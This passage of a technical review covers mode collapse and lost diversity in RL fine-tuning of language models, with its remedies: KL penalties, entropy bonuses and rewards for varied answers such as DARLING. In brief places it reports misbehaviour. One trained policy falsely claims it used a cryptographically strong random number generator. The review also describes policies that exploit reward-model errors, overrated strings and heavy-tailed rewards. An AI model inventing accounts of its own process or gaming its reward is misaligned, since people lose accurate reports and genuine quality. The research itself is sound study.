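Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at the path that training takes instead of its destination. They study a policy that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes and follows the exact gradient of the expected reward. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of two outcomes, and let a₁ and a₂ be their advantages, meaning their rewards minus the policy's current average reward. The log odds then change at the rate

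d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

The probabilities appear here because the policy samples a common answer more often and so reinforces it more often. Suppose a policy gives one correct answer with probability 0.5, another with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.6 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4. The log odds of the common correct answer relative to the rare one grow at a rate of 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the common answer pulls further ahead even though both earn the same reward.

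Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable whenever the objective is expected reward alone. In practice, it may take a very long time, because the advantages shrink as wrong answers disappear, which slows the drift. A run that stops early may still have several answers left. The derivation also leaves out the KL penalty. With a penalty, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds between equally good answers, so the penalty eventually counteracts the drift.

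The drift can happen even when a policy explores well. In one test, a policy moved through a grid towards two destinations with the same reward, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. When trained with ordinary GRPO and an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, the policy found both destinations early on but ended up going almost only to the one with more paths. In text, an idea that the policy can phrase in many ways may have a similar advantage over one it can phrase in only a few.

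Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. In the example above, the log odds between the two correct answers fall at a rate of 0.8 instead of rising, so the two probabilities move towards equality. In general, the policy settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. In GRPO, the method estimates probabilities from the sampled group, so if 8 of 16 answers are the same, their reward doubles. A floor on the estimated probability keeps the rewards of rare answers from becoming too large.

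Sinha and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have a known list of valid answers. The scaled version found 44% of the valid answers on causal puzzles, compared with 16% for ordinary GRPO. The corresponding figures were 90% and 32% on spatial puzzles, and 61% and 10% on logical ones. The 44% came from the best of 15 combinations of group size and floor. The worst found 18%, so the method needs careful tuning.

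The evidence from drug design is harder to interpret. On one molecule-generation task, Sinha and colleagues' scaled method found 1,478 molecules above the reward threshold, while their baseline, the standard method REINVENT, found one. On a task with the same name and threshold, GX-Chen and colleagues' REINVENT baseline found more than 5,000, and needed about 1,400 evaluations to find the first hundred. The set-ups differ, but the comparison suggests that Sinha and colleagues' baseline was unusually weak.

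Inverse probability scaling does not carry over easily to RLHF. Two essays are almost never identical, so each would count as a separate outcome with the same estimated probability. The scaling would then multiply every reward by the same factor, which GRPO cancels when it divides by the standard deviation. The method would need a way to recognise answers that are essentially the same. It also aims to make probabilities proportional to rewards, which requires a meaningful zero that Bradley-Terry scores lack. Scores of 2 and 1 would give a split of 67% to 33%, but adding 10 to both would change it to 52% to 48%.

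### Where narrowing occurs in practice

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues made the first detailed comparison of training stages in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They had a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model write 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts after supervised fine-tuning, and again after PPO. PPO made summaries of the same post much more alike, as measured by distinct n-grams and by embeddings. A third measure, which counts how often sentences from different summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference.

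Kirk and colleagues also compared summaries of different posts. PPO made these slightly more alike, while best-of-16 with the same reward model left them at least as varied as before, so the reward model alone cannot explain the change. A stronger KL penalty reduced the variety of summaries for a single post, although in theory it should keep the policy closer to the more varied reference model.

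Early work established that PPO narrowed summaries, but found no meaningful loss of diversity in models trained to follow general instructions. The researchers suspect that their diversity measures, which were designed for short texts, work poorly on longer answers, so how widely the narrowing applied remained unclear.

Karouzos and colleagues studied this in more detail, testing 13 versions of Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. The Think models first learned from reasoning written by two other language models, and the Instruct models from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The table shows each stage's effect on embedding distance, as a percentage of the pretrained model's distance.

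| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of diversity in the Think and Instruct models came before reinforcement learning. The Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model, and supervised fine-tuning then restored a median of 40% of the diversity that model had lost. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this recovery mainly to the broader data, though retraining an already narrowed model may also have contributed.

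These results do not show that policy-gradient training is harmless. The reinforcement learning in Olmo 3 used rewards from checkable tasks and no KL penalty, so it provides little evidence about training against a learned reward model. RL-Zero also kept its variety partly because it improved less. Its models solved 50% to 61% of school maths problems, compared with 93% for the final Think model. The theory of GX-Chen and of Sinha describes where training eventually leads, and these runs may have stopped well before that point.

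Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes. To exclude these, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct answers only. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for 83% of the loss on instructions with checkable requirements, 57% to 64% on maths, and less than 10% on one of two programming tests. The narrowing still reduced the benefit of majority voting. A majority vote over 16 answers raised the pretrained model's accuracy on school maths by 24 points but the Think model's by only 0.4, because the Think model's answers were nearly always the same.

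The training stage that narrows outputs most can also differ between models in the same family. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, in stories written by the earlier OLMo 2 models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 42% and DPO by 21%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 15% and DPO by 26%. In a separate comparison, DPO and PPO had almost the same effect after supervised fine-tuning. DPO lowered the branching factor from 2.35 to 2.17, and PPO lowered it to 2.19.

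Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate its data, so its effect on diversity depends on how varied the data are. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) divided the average similarity of a model's answers by that of the human answers it was meant to imitate. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are too alike, and one below 1 means they are too varied. On programming problems, four small models started with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning on human solutions moved them towards 1 from both sides. On survey questions, three of the four started between 1.6 and 2.9, and all four ended close to 1. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference in similarity cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, so a model that imitates varied data closely enough must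 produce varied answers.

A single training stage can make outputs more varied in one respect and less varied in another. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, supervised fine-tuning on human feedback made the models' teaching strategies more varied but their vocabulary less so. It also made questions more common than in the human data, with 41.5% of the model's comments containing them, compared with 27% of the human comments. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* similarly found that supervised and reward-based training have different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and of whole outputs.

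Narrowing can also make it hard to get lost answers back by asking for them. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favour one side of questions about cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF all made the trained side dominant and left the models less able to give the other side's answer when instructed to. With both DPO and RLHF, a weaker KL penalty reduced this ability further after the same number of training steps, as the exponential formula would suggest. Most failures occurred on questions where the model could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested view. Training it only to recognise the matching answers restored much of its ability to give them on request, while its default preference stayed mostly the same.

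## KL penalties and entropy bonuses against degenerate text

A KL penalty lowers the policy's reward as it moves away from the reference model, and an entropy bonus raises the reward when the policy spreads its probability over more tokens. Both discourage the policy from putting all its probability on a few answers, but only the KL penalty also discourages unreadable text.

### From token probabilities to a training signal

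The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. There are far too many possible answers to calculate the KL divergence exactly, so developers estimate it from the ones the policy samples. For each sampled token, let s be the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. Two common estimates of the token's contribution are

K1 = −log s

K3 = s − 1 − log s

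If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25, then s is 0.5, K1 is 0.69 and K3 is 0.19. K1 and K3 have the same average over many samples because s averages to one. K3 usually fluctuates less, though, and is never negative.

RLHF with PPO subtracts β times the KL estimate from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss, which training minimises. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tried both estimates in both places. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems with checkable answers.

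| | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Stable, and the best results | Unstable at several values of β |
| K3 | Partial or complete collapse at every β tested | Stable |

Only using K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient on average. When K1 is used in the loss, its average gradient is zero because token probabilities must sum to one, so it adds noise to training without pulling the policy towards the reference model.

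Using K3 as the KL penalty in the reward can push the policy away from the reference model. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy has reduced this to 0.05, K3 is 6.7. Sampling the token then incurs a large penalty, which lowers its probability further. K1 would be −2.3, a bonus that raises the token's probability back towards 0.5.

Using K3 in the loss, as GRPO made popular, gives the gradient of a forward KL penalty on each token. Training is stable with this method, but using K1 in the reward gave better results. With β at 0.05, the Qwen model scored an average of 6% higher in relative terms with K1 on maths, and 19% higher on college science questions outside its training. The Llama model scored 16% and 4% higher, respectively.

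An entropy bonus needs only the policy's own probabilities. At each position, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the policy is certain of the next token and log 50,000, or 10.8, when 50,000 tokens are equally likely. Developers usually average H over the positions in an answer and add a small multiple of it to the objective. The two terms can also work together. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses both in a PPO loss that trains a reward model against a generator of flawed reasoning steps. Removing the entropy bonus lowered the average accuracy of a language model guided by that reward model from 85.2% to 80.9%.

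### Why the reference model matters

Since KL is the average of log π − log π_ref over the policy's answers, and entropy is the average of −log π, the penalty splits into two parts:

−β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · H(π) + β · E[log π_ref(y|x)]

Here H(π) is the entropy over whole answers. The first part is an entropy bonus, and the second rewards text to which the reference model assigns high probability. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) points out that if the reference model gave every string the same probability, the second part would be a constant, leaving only the entropy bonus.

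With an entropy bonus alone, the optimal policy is proportional to exp(r/β), so a readable answer and a random string with the same score are equally likely. Random strings far outnumber readable answers. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, each chosen from 50,000 options, of which about 100 continue the text readably. Readable answers would then have to score 100 · β · log 500 points higher than random strings, or about 25 points at β = 0.04, to get half of the total probability. Training starts from a readable model and normally stops long before it reaches this optimum, but an entropy bonus still pushes the policy toward it.

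The reference model removes most of this problem because it gives random strings almost no probability. But favouring likely text isn't enough on its own either, because a policy could do that by repeating the single most likely answer.

### What happens without the penalty

Khalifa and colleagues observed these failures separately in early experiments with GPT-2. In 17 versions of the task, they gave the model a reward of 1 for text that met a condition and 0 otherwise. The conditions included containing a certain word, covering a certain topic, and being rated very positive by a classifier. The table shows sample outputs for the last condition.

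| Training method | Typical output | Copies among 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient on the reward alone | "High quality performance high quality performance product" | 1 |
| Policy gradient on the reward times GPT-2's probability for the text | A sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism | 10,000 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | The same sentence, and one about local news coverage | 4,418 and 3,560 |
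| Khalifa and colleagues' method | Varied, readable sentences | 1 |

Policy-gradient training on the reward alone produced degenerate text, though the samples shown were all different. Multiplying the reward by GPT-2's probability for the text made the output readable but removed all variety. PPO with a KL penalty did better than either, but two sentences still made up 80% of its output.

The objective cannot have caused that collapse. All text that met the condition earned the same reward, and the optimal policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among answers with equal rewards. GPT-2 would be unlikely to write the same sentence about journalism in almost half of its positive texts, so PPO must have failed to reach the optimum.

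Khalifa and colleagues instead restricted GPT-2's own distribution to text that met the condition, then trained the policy to match the restricted distribution. Across the 17 tasks, the resulting policies produced the most varied text and stayed closest to GPT-2, but some outputs still failed the condition at the end of training. The method can also set targets for the outputs as a whole. When the target was for half of the generated biographies to be about women, the share rose from 7% to about 36%.

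*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) lists earlier reports of degeneration in translation, summarisation, story writing, dialogue and code generation, and argues from them that maximising reward is the wrong goal for a model that should produce a range of texts. Under the KL penalty, training resembles updating a belief, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the optimal policy as the posterior.

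To support this view, Korbak and colleagues note that reward maximisation without a KL term degenerates, while matching a target distribution without reward maximisation works well. The KL term therefore seems to be what keeps output readable. Their account also distinguishes choosing a bad target from failing to reach a good one, as PPO did with GPT-2. They acknowledge that it gives little help in choosing β, and the target itself may be narrow when β is small.

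Singhal and colleagues later tested the KL penalty with a reward that depended only on length. Policies trained on this reward had nearly matched ordinary RLHF, which is surprising because a policy could reach a target length by repeating itself. The researchers therefore repeated the training with the KL weight set to zero. Win rates are against the starting model, as judged by simulated annotators.

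| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target length, in tokens | 156 | 250 | 120 |
| Mean length with KL penalty | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Mean length without it | 167 | 248 | 163 |
| Win rate with KL penalty | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate without it | 53% | 58% | 51% |

On RLCD, removing the KL penalty eliminated almost all of the improvement. Singhal and colleagues suggest that repetitive text has a high KL divergence from the starting model, so the penalty pushes the policy to reach the target length by adding description instead. On Stack, removing the penalty made almost no difference, perhaps because answers there were already 203 tokens long and needed to grow by only a quarter, while RLCD answers had to double in length. The RLCD policy without the penalty also overshot its target by 43 tokens, so poorly controlled training may account for part of the lost improvement.

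### When the penalty fails

A KL penalty works best against text that the reference model would almost never write. Kwa and colleagues searched for strings that a 7-billion-parameter reward model called Starling would overrate. The best string they found scored 1.9 points more than Llama's average answer, but its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would gain 0.02 points of reward and add 13 to its KL divergence. Even at β = 0.04, the KL penalty would be 0.53 points, so writing the string would lower the policy's net reward.

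Long answers incur a much smaller KL penalty than degenerate text. In the earlier example of a length bias of 0.6 points per 100 words, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 wrote answers 150 words longer on average. The extra length raises the reward by 0.9 points and the KL divergence by 4.5, which adds a penalty of 0.45 points. The KL penalty can therefore keep a policy's text readable while allowing most of the damage from a length bias that every reward model in an ensemble shares.

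A small β also weakens the protection against strange text. If an answer is e^200 times less likely than a normal one under the reference model, it needs a reward advantage of 8 points to become equally likely under the optimal policy at β = 0.04, but only 0.2 points at β = 0.001. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the optimal policy gets arbitrarily close to a single strategy when the gap between the best and second-best rewards is large enough relative to β.

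The penalty also depends on a good reference model. If the reference model often repeats phrases, the penalty does little to stop the policy from doing the same, and if it almost never finds the right answer, the penalty discourages the policy from giving that answer. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, using small models that had to find paths through a graph. Without a KL penalty, policy-gradient training could reach perfect accuracy on the training problems, but the variety of paths kept shrinking even afterwards. The penalty preserved variety and helped on new problems when the starting model was reasonably capable, though it sometimes reduced accuracy.

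Heavy-tailed errors cause a more basic failure, because a policy can then earn a huge reward with almost no KL divergence and without getting any better. Kwa and colleagues prove this by raising the total probability of answers whose reward exceeds some high threshold t to c/t. Each of these answers has a reward of at least t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is roughly α log(α/p), where α = c/t is the new probability of these answers and p is their old one.

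For example, suppose that the reference model's rewards exceed t with probability 1/t², and c is 10. When t is 1,000, the policy raises this probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, for a KL divergence of about 0.08. When t is a million, the divergence is only about 0.00015, and the average reward still rises by at least 10. If the rewards were normally distributed, extreme rewards would be so rare that the same change would produce a divergence of about ct/2, which grows with t.

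Kwa and colleagues stress that such policies are only one way to earn a high reward, and that training will not necessarily find them. A reward with an upper limit rules them out. Limiting the KL divergence does not rule them out, so developers who adjust β to hold the divergence at a fixed level may still get a policy that earns most of its reward from rare, extreme errors.

### Why some recipes drop the penalty

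When a program checks each answer, the reward is usually 0 or 1, and meaningless text fails the check. A reference model is then less necessary for keeping the output readable, and the KL penalty can limit useful changes to the policy. In Shah and colleagues' maths experiments, smaller values of β gave higher accuracy in both stable set-ups. Dropping the penalty also saves the computation of running the reference model on every answer.

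The penalty can still make training more stable. To save time, large training runs often generate answers with a version of the policy that is several updates old. Shah and colleagues found that this could make training unstable without a KL penalty, and that a penalty weight of just 0.005 helped prevent the instability. Regularly replacing the reference model with a newer copy of the policy can also close the gap, according to earlier work they cite.

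Without a penalty, entropy usually falls fast. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven open models from four families with three algorithms and a KL weight of zero. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. A simple formula fitted the relation:

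R = −a · exp(H) + b

R is performance on validation problems, H is the policy's entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. When H is small, exp(H) is close to 1 + H, so the gain in performance is roughly proportional to the entropy lost. The formula also implies that performance can't exceed b − a, the value it reaches when H is zero.

Entropy falls mainly when training reinforces tokens that the policy already favours. Cui and colleagues therefore intervene only on tokens that have both a high log probability and a high advantage. Their Clip-Cov method limits the updates on some of these tokens. KL-Cov adds a KL penalty to the most extreme ones, about 0.02% of all tokens in the settings listed by *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026). This penalty measures distance from the policy that generated the batch, so it slows the loss of entropy but does not pull the text back towards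 the original model. According to verl's *Recipe*, the method's guide in an open-source training library, the two methods beat GRPO by an average of 2.0% on a model with 7 billion parameters and 6.4% on one with 32 billion.

PPO and GRPO also change entropy through clipping, which limits how far an update can move each token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim et al., 2025) shows that clipping updates that reinforce tokens lowers entropy, while clipping updates that discourage them raises it. Developers can slow the loss of entropy without adding an entropy bonus by loosening the limit on reinforcing updates or tightening the limit on discouraging ones.

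Training on fewer problems may also help. In Chen and colleagues' long maths run, the share of problems that the policy solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%. Further updates on these problems improved the policy little and mostly made its solutions less varied. When Chen and colleagues updated the policy only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 on hard benchmarks rose above the original model's.

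### Other divergences

Some researchers keep a penalty but replace reverse KL. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) compares reverse KL with forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each of two distributions is from their average. Forward KL heavily penalises the policy for abandoning any solution that the reference model often gives. The policy used several styles of solution with forward KL but only one with reverse KL. Forward KL and Jensen–Shannon also improved pass@1 and pass@k.

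These results can be reconciled with GX-Chen and colleagues' finding that forward KL can also have a narrow optimum, because a penalty can preserve variety over a limited training run even if its eventual optimum is narrow. The theorem in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* covers Jensen–Shannon as well as KL, so changing the divergence does not remove the need for a suitable β.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) follows Khalifa and colleagues in training the policy to match a target distribution, but lets developers choose how to measure the mismatch. The measure is close to forward KL when a parameter α is near 0, and shifts smoothly to reverse KL as α nears 1. With a low α, the policy covers more of the target's answers but may also give noticeable probability to poor ones. Raising α makes the policy more precise, though it may then miss some good answers.

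### When more entropy is only noise

An entropy bonus rewards randomness whether it leads to a new idea or a mistake. If the bonus gives the policy a 1% chance of choosing a ruinous token at each step, only 0.7% of 500-token answers will contain no such token, compared with 61% if the chance is 0.1%. Extra randomness is more useful where the text could reasonably continue in several ways. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) finds that entropy is higher at words that direct an argument, such as "because" and "however". Its method adds a limited bonus to the advantage of high-entropy tokens, which gives them more credit without directly training the policy to increase entropy.

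High entropy also does not reliably indicate a healthy run. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports one method whose entropy fell almost to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model solved 71% of the problems in a standard maths test. The score of a model of the same size trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 updates. Its answers ran to the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes a run without Clip-Cov whose entropy stayed "alive but undirected" while its accuracy fluctuated.

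Lowering entropy can even improve reasoning. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) achieves this with negative entropy as the only reward and no correct answers to learn from. The drawback may be overconfidence, since *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that a policy's confidence matches its accuracy less well as its entropy collapses.

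Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, attribute part of this disagreement to how many correct solutions a problem has. An entropy bonus helped on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, often in several ways. On MATH500, where correct solutions vary less, the policy did worse than ordinary GRPO with an entropy bonus and better with an entropy penalty.

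Their own method, differential smoothing, encourages variety only among correct answers. In its simplest form, a correct answer y earns

r(y) − γ · log π_ref(y)

and an incorrect answer keeps its ordinary reward. The weight γ sets how much extra reward goes to correct answers that the reference model rarely gives. A general bonus of this kind also raises the reward of rare mistakes.

Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer 45% of the time and another 5% of the time. It gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and each of 100 other wrong answers 0.1% of the time. The reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, β is 0.5 and γ is 0.25. The optimal policies are as follows.

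| | Share of answers that are correct | Odds between the two correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 88% | 9 to 1 |
| Bonus for all rare answers | 64% | 3 to 1 |
| Bonus for rare correct answers only | 93% | 3 to 1 |

Gai and colleagues prove more generally that, for any policy trained with the general bonus, suitable settings of differential smoothing give a policy that is at least as accurate and as varied, within the same limit on distance from the reference model. In experiments, a version for GRPO that also discourages rare wrong answers improved pass@1 and pass@k on Countdown and maths by up to 6.7%.

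The method requires a way to identify correct answers, which makes it hard to use in RLHF. A developer could treat every answer above a certain reward-model score as correct, but this would also encourage variety among bad answers that the reward model overrates. Like MARA, the method would also tend to favour long answers.

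## Rewards for answers that differ from one another

Entropy bonuses and bonuses for improbable answers can both reward an old idea in unusual phrasing, because unusual phrasing is improbable too. A more direct way to keep answers varied is to compare several finished answers to the same prompt and give more reward to those that differ from the rest. This is convenient in GRPO, which already samples a group of answers for every prompt.

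### From a group of answers to an update

Each round of training starts with the policy writing n answers to a prompt, which the reward model scores for quality. A distance measure d then compares the answers in pairs, and each answer's difference score is its average distance from the others:

Div(y_i) = [1/(n − 1)] · Σ d(y_i, y_j), summed over every j other than i

The developer combines each answer's quality and its difference from the other answers into a single reward. GRPO then updates the policy as usual, according to how far each answer's reward is above or below the group average.

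Adding quality and difference can give very different results from multiplying them. Suppose a policy writes four replies to a request for a joke. A and B tell the same joke in different words, C tells another joke, and D is an unreadable string. The distance is 0 between A and B, 0.5 between C and either A or B, and 1 between D and any other reply.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
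| Difference | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Sum minus group average | −0.02 | −0.12 | +0.05 | +0.08 |
| Product | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Product minus group average | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.06 | −0.10 |

If the two scores are added, the unreadable string earns the highest reward, and training makes the best joke slightly less likely. If they are multiplied, the string earns the lowest reward because its quality score is close to zero. Developers who add the scores also have to choose the weight of the difference score carefully, because D would rank below C if that weight were less than 0.9 times the weight of the quality score.

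Like inverse probability scaling, multiplication needs a meaningful zero, which Bradley-Terry scores lack. Adding 10 to all four quality scores would make D win, with a product of 10.1 against 6.9 for C. Multiplication also favours copies when scores are negative. An answer that scores −2 stays at −2 if it is unique but rises to −1 if its difference score is 0.5. Addition avoids both problems, because subtracting the group average removes any constant added to the scores.

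### DARLING

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) multiply each answer's quality score by a score for how much it differs from the other answers. Their method, Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning (DARLING), measures difference with a classifier that predicts whether two answers mean the same thing. They trained the classifier on about 1,000 pairs of answers that people had labelled for NoveltyBench, a benchmark of prompts with many good answers. It matched the human labels on 78 of 100 new pairs.

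The classifier sorts each group into clusters of equivalent answers, and an answer's difference score is the share of the other answers that are outside its cluster. If two of four jokes about programming use the same pun on "bug", those two each score 2/3. Each of the other two scores 1 if it differs from every other joke.

Li and colleagues trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 10,000 real user prompts, sampling eight answers to each. An 8-billion-parameter reward model called Athene scored the quality of the answers. They compared DARLING with ordinary GRPO, with DivPO, a variant of DPO that favours the most unusual of the good answers, and with GRPO-Unlikeliness, which raises the reward of answers that the policy rarely gives.

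The table's first two columns show win rates judged by GPT-4o, the first on general instructions (AlpacaEval, corrected for length) and the second on creative writing (Arena-Hard). The third shows an Elo rating for creative writing, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgments. The last shows the number of distinct answers per NoveltyBench prompt.

| | General instructions | Creative writing | Elo rating | Distinct answers |
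|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B starting model | 31.9% | 7.1% | 636 | 5.28 |
| 8B, GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 659 | 2.08 |
| 8B, DivPO | 43.5% | 54.4% | 639 | 4.34 |
| 8B, GRPO-Unlikeliness | 45.6% | 59.5% | 724 | 3.53 |
| 8B, DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 905 | 5.49 |
| 70B starting model | 44.6% | 17.7% | 737 | 2.95 |
| 70B, GRPO | 73.3% | 89.7% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| 70B, GRPO-Unlikeliness | 69.5% | 84.2% | 1346 | 3.15 |
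| 70B, DARLING | 80.4% | 91.2% | 1531 | 4.26 |

DARLING did best in every column at both model sizes. With the smaller model, it mainly preserved the variety that GRPO removed, while with the larger model it added some variety.

Part of DARLING's gain in quality comes from leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which amplifies small scoring errors. When Li and colleagues removed that division from ordinary GRPO, the 8B policy's win rate rose to 52.6% on general instructions and 68.1% on creative writing, but the number of distinct answers rose only to 2.28. Compared with this fairer baseline, DARLING's difference score added 2.6 points to the win rate on general instructions and less than one point on creative writing, but it more than doubled the number of distinct answers.

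Li and colleagues also tried putting both scores on a common scale and adding them. This did almost as well as multiplying them, with 53.2% on general instructions, 69.2% on creative writing and 5.23 distinct answers. They preferred multiplication partly because it has no weight to tune.

The count of distinct answers may overstate DARLING's diversity, because the benchmark's classifier was trained on the same human labels as the one used in DARLING's training. A policy that exploits one classifier's mistakes may also exploit the other's. When asked to pick a number between 1 and 100, the 70B starting model picked 53 four times. The DARLING policy picked 53, 73, 67 and 53, but some of the variety in its replies came from invented explanations, since three of the four falsely attributed the choice to a cryptographically strong random number generator.

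For maths, Li and colleagues trained another classifier to recognise whether two solutions use different strategies, using labels from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Correct answers received 1, and wrong answers received 0 however unusual they were. On four competition benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy solved an average of 26.9% of problems on one attempt, compared with 23.4% with GRPO. With 128 attempts, the figures were 61.0% and 53.4%, and the gain was larger for a 14-billion-parameter policy, at 10.2 points.

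### Reducing the reward of crowded answers

Two other methods for maths replace the clusters with a continuous measure of similarity between embeddings. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, divide each answer's reward by its total similarity to the group:

adjusted r_i = r_i / [1 + Σ s(y_i, y_j)], summed over every j other than i

where s is the cosine similarity. In a group of six, a correct answer with a similarity of 0.9 to each of the others earns 1/5.5, or 0.18. A correct answer with a similarity of 0.5 to each of them earns 1/3.5, or 0.29. The sum is a rough estimate of how often the policy writes answers of that kind, so this resembles inverse probability scaling but works even when no two answers are identical.

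The gains were modest. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 7,000 problems, the adjustment raised average accuracy on five benchmarks by 1.9 points over GRPO and by 2.2 points, to 58.2%, over a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the gain over the same variant was 0.8 points. The largest reported gain on a single benchmark was 6.7 points, or two of its 30 problems.

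Embedding similarity may also reflect style more than method. To show that ordinary rewards overlook variety, Chen and colleagues present two correct solutions to the same sequence problem. One is rambling and contains self-corrections, while the other defines its notation and includes a check of the result. Rewarding such differences could teach a policy to vary its tone without varying how it solves problems.

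Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, ask how much the variety of the whole group would change if one answer were missing. Let m_i be answer i's average similarity to the others. The variety of a group S, and the credit of answer i, are

D(S) = average of −log(1 + m_i) over the group

credit_i = D(S) − D(S without answer i)

Suppose a group contains two identical answers and a third with no similarity to either. The group's variety is −0.27. Removing one of the copies would raise the variety to 0, so each copy gets a credit of −0.27. Removing the third answer would lower it to −0.69, so the third answer gets a credit of +0.42. SetPO multiplies these credits by a weight λ and adds them to GRPO's usual training signal.

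Adding the credits is safer here than in the joke example. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, their standardised GRPO signals differ by at least two points, so a small λ cannot make an unusual wrong answer score higher than a correct one. But if every answer is wrong, the signal is zero for all of them, so only the credits remain and training makes the most unusual mistakes more likely. In DARLING, the product would be zero for every answer, so the group would have no effect.

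On six maths benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO solved 47.2% of problems on average, and adding SetPO raised this to 52.8%. Adding SetPO to DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, raised the average from 51.7% to 53.8%. On the number puzzle Countdown, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with SetPO found at least two different correct answers for 415 problems, compared with 351 for GRPO. On those problems, it found an average of 3.5 correct answers, compared with 2.3 for GRPO.

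Rewards for varied answers suit Countdown, where a problem can have many solutions, but the maths results suggest that variety during training can also help a policy find a single correct answer. Neither DRA-GRPO nor SetPO has been tested with a learned reward model, which would be a harder test because the reward model's mistakes would enter the same formulas.

### Role-play and short stories

In open-ended writing, a language model usually has to judge quality. In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) train small models to play characters. A judge compares pairs of replies twice, swapping their order the second time, and pairs with inconsistent verdicts are dropped from training. The winner gets a positive reward and the loser a negative one. Each reply also gets up to one point for its embedding's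 distance from the centre of a small subgroup of replies.

The next table compares versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. "Scalar reward" means that a separate score for each reply replaced the judge's comparisons. Clusters are groups of replies with similar embeddings.

| | Character style | General answer quality | Clusters of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.04 | 3.11 | 3.28 |
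| Comparisons only | 4.97 | 2.81 | 1.84 |
| Comparisons plus difference | 4.99 | 2.60 | 2.27 |
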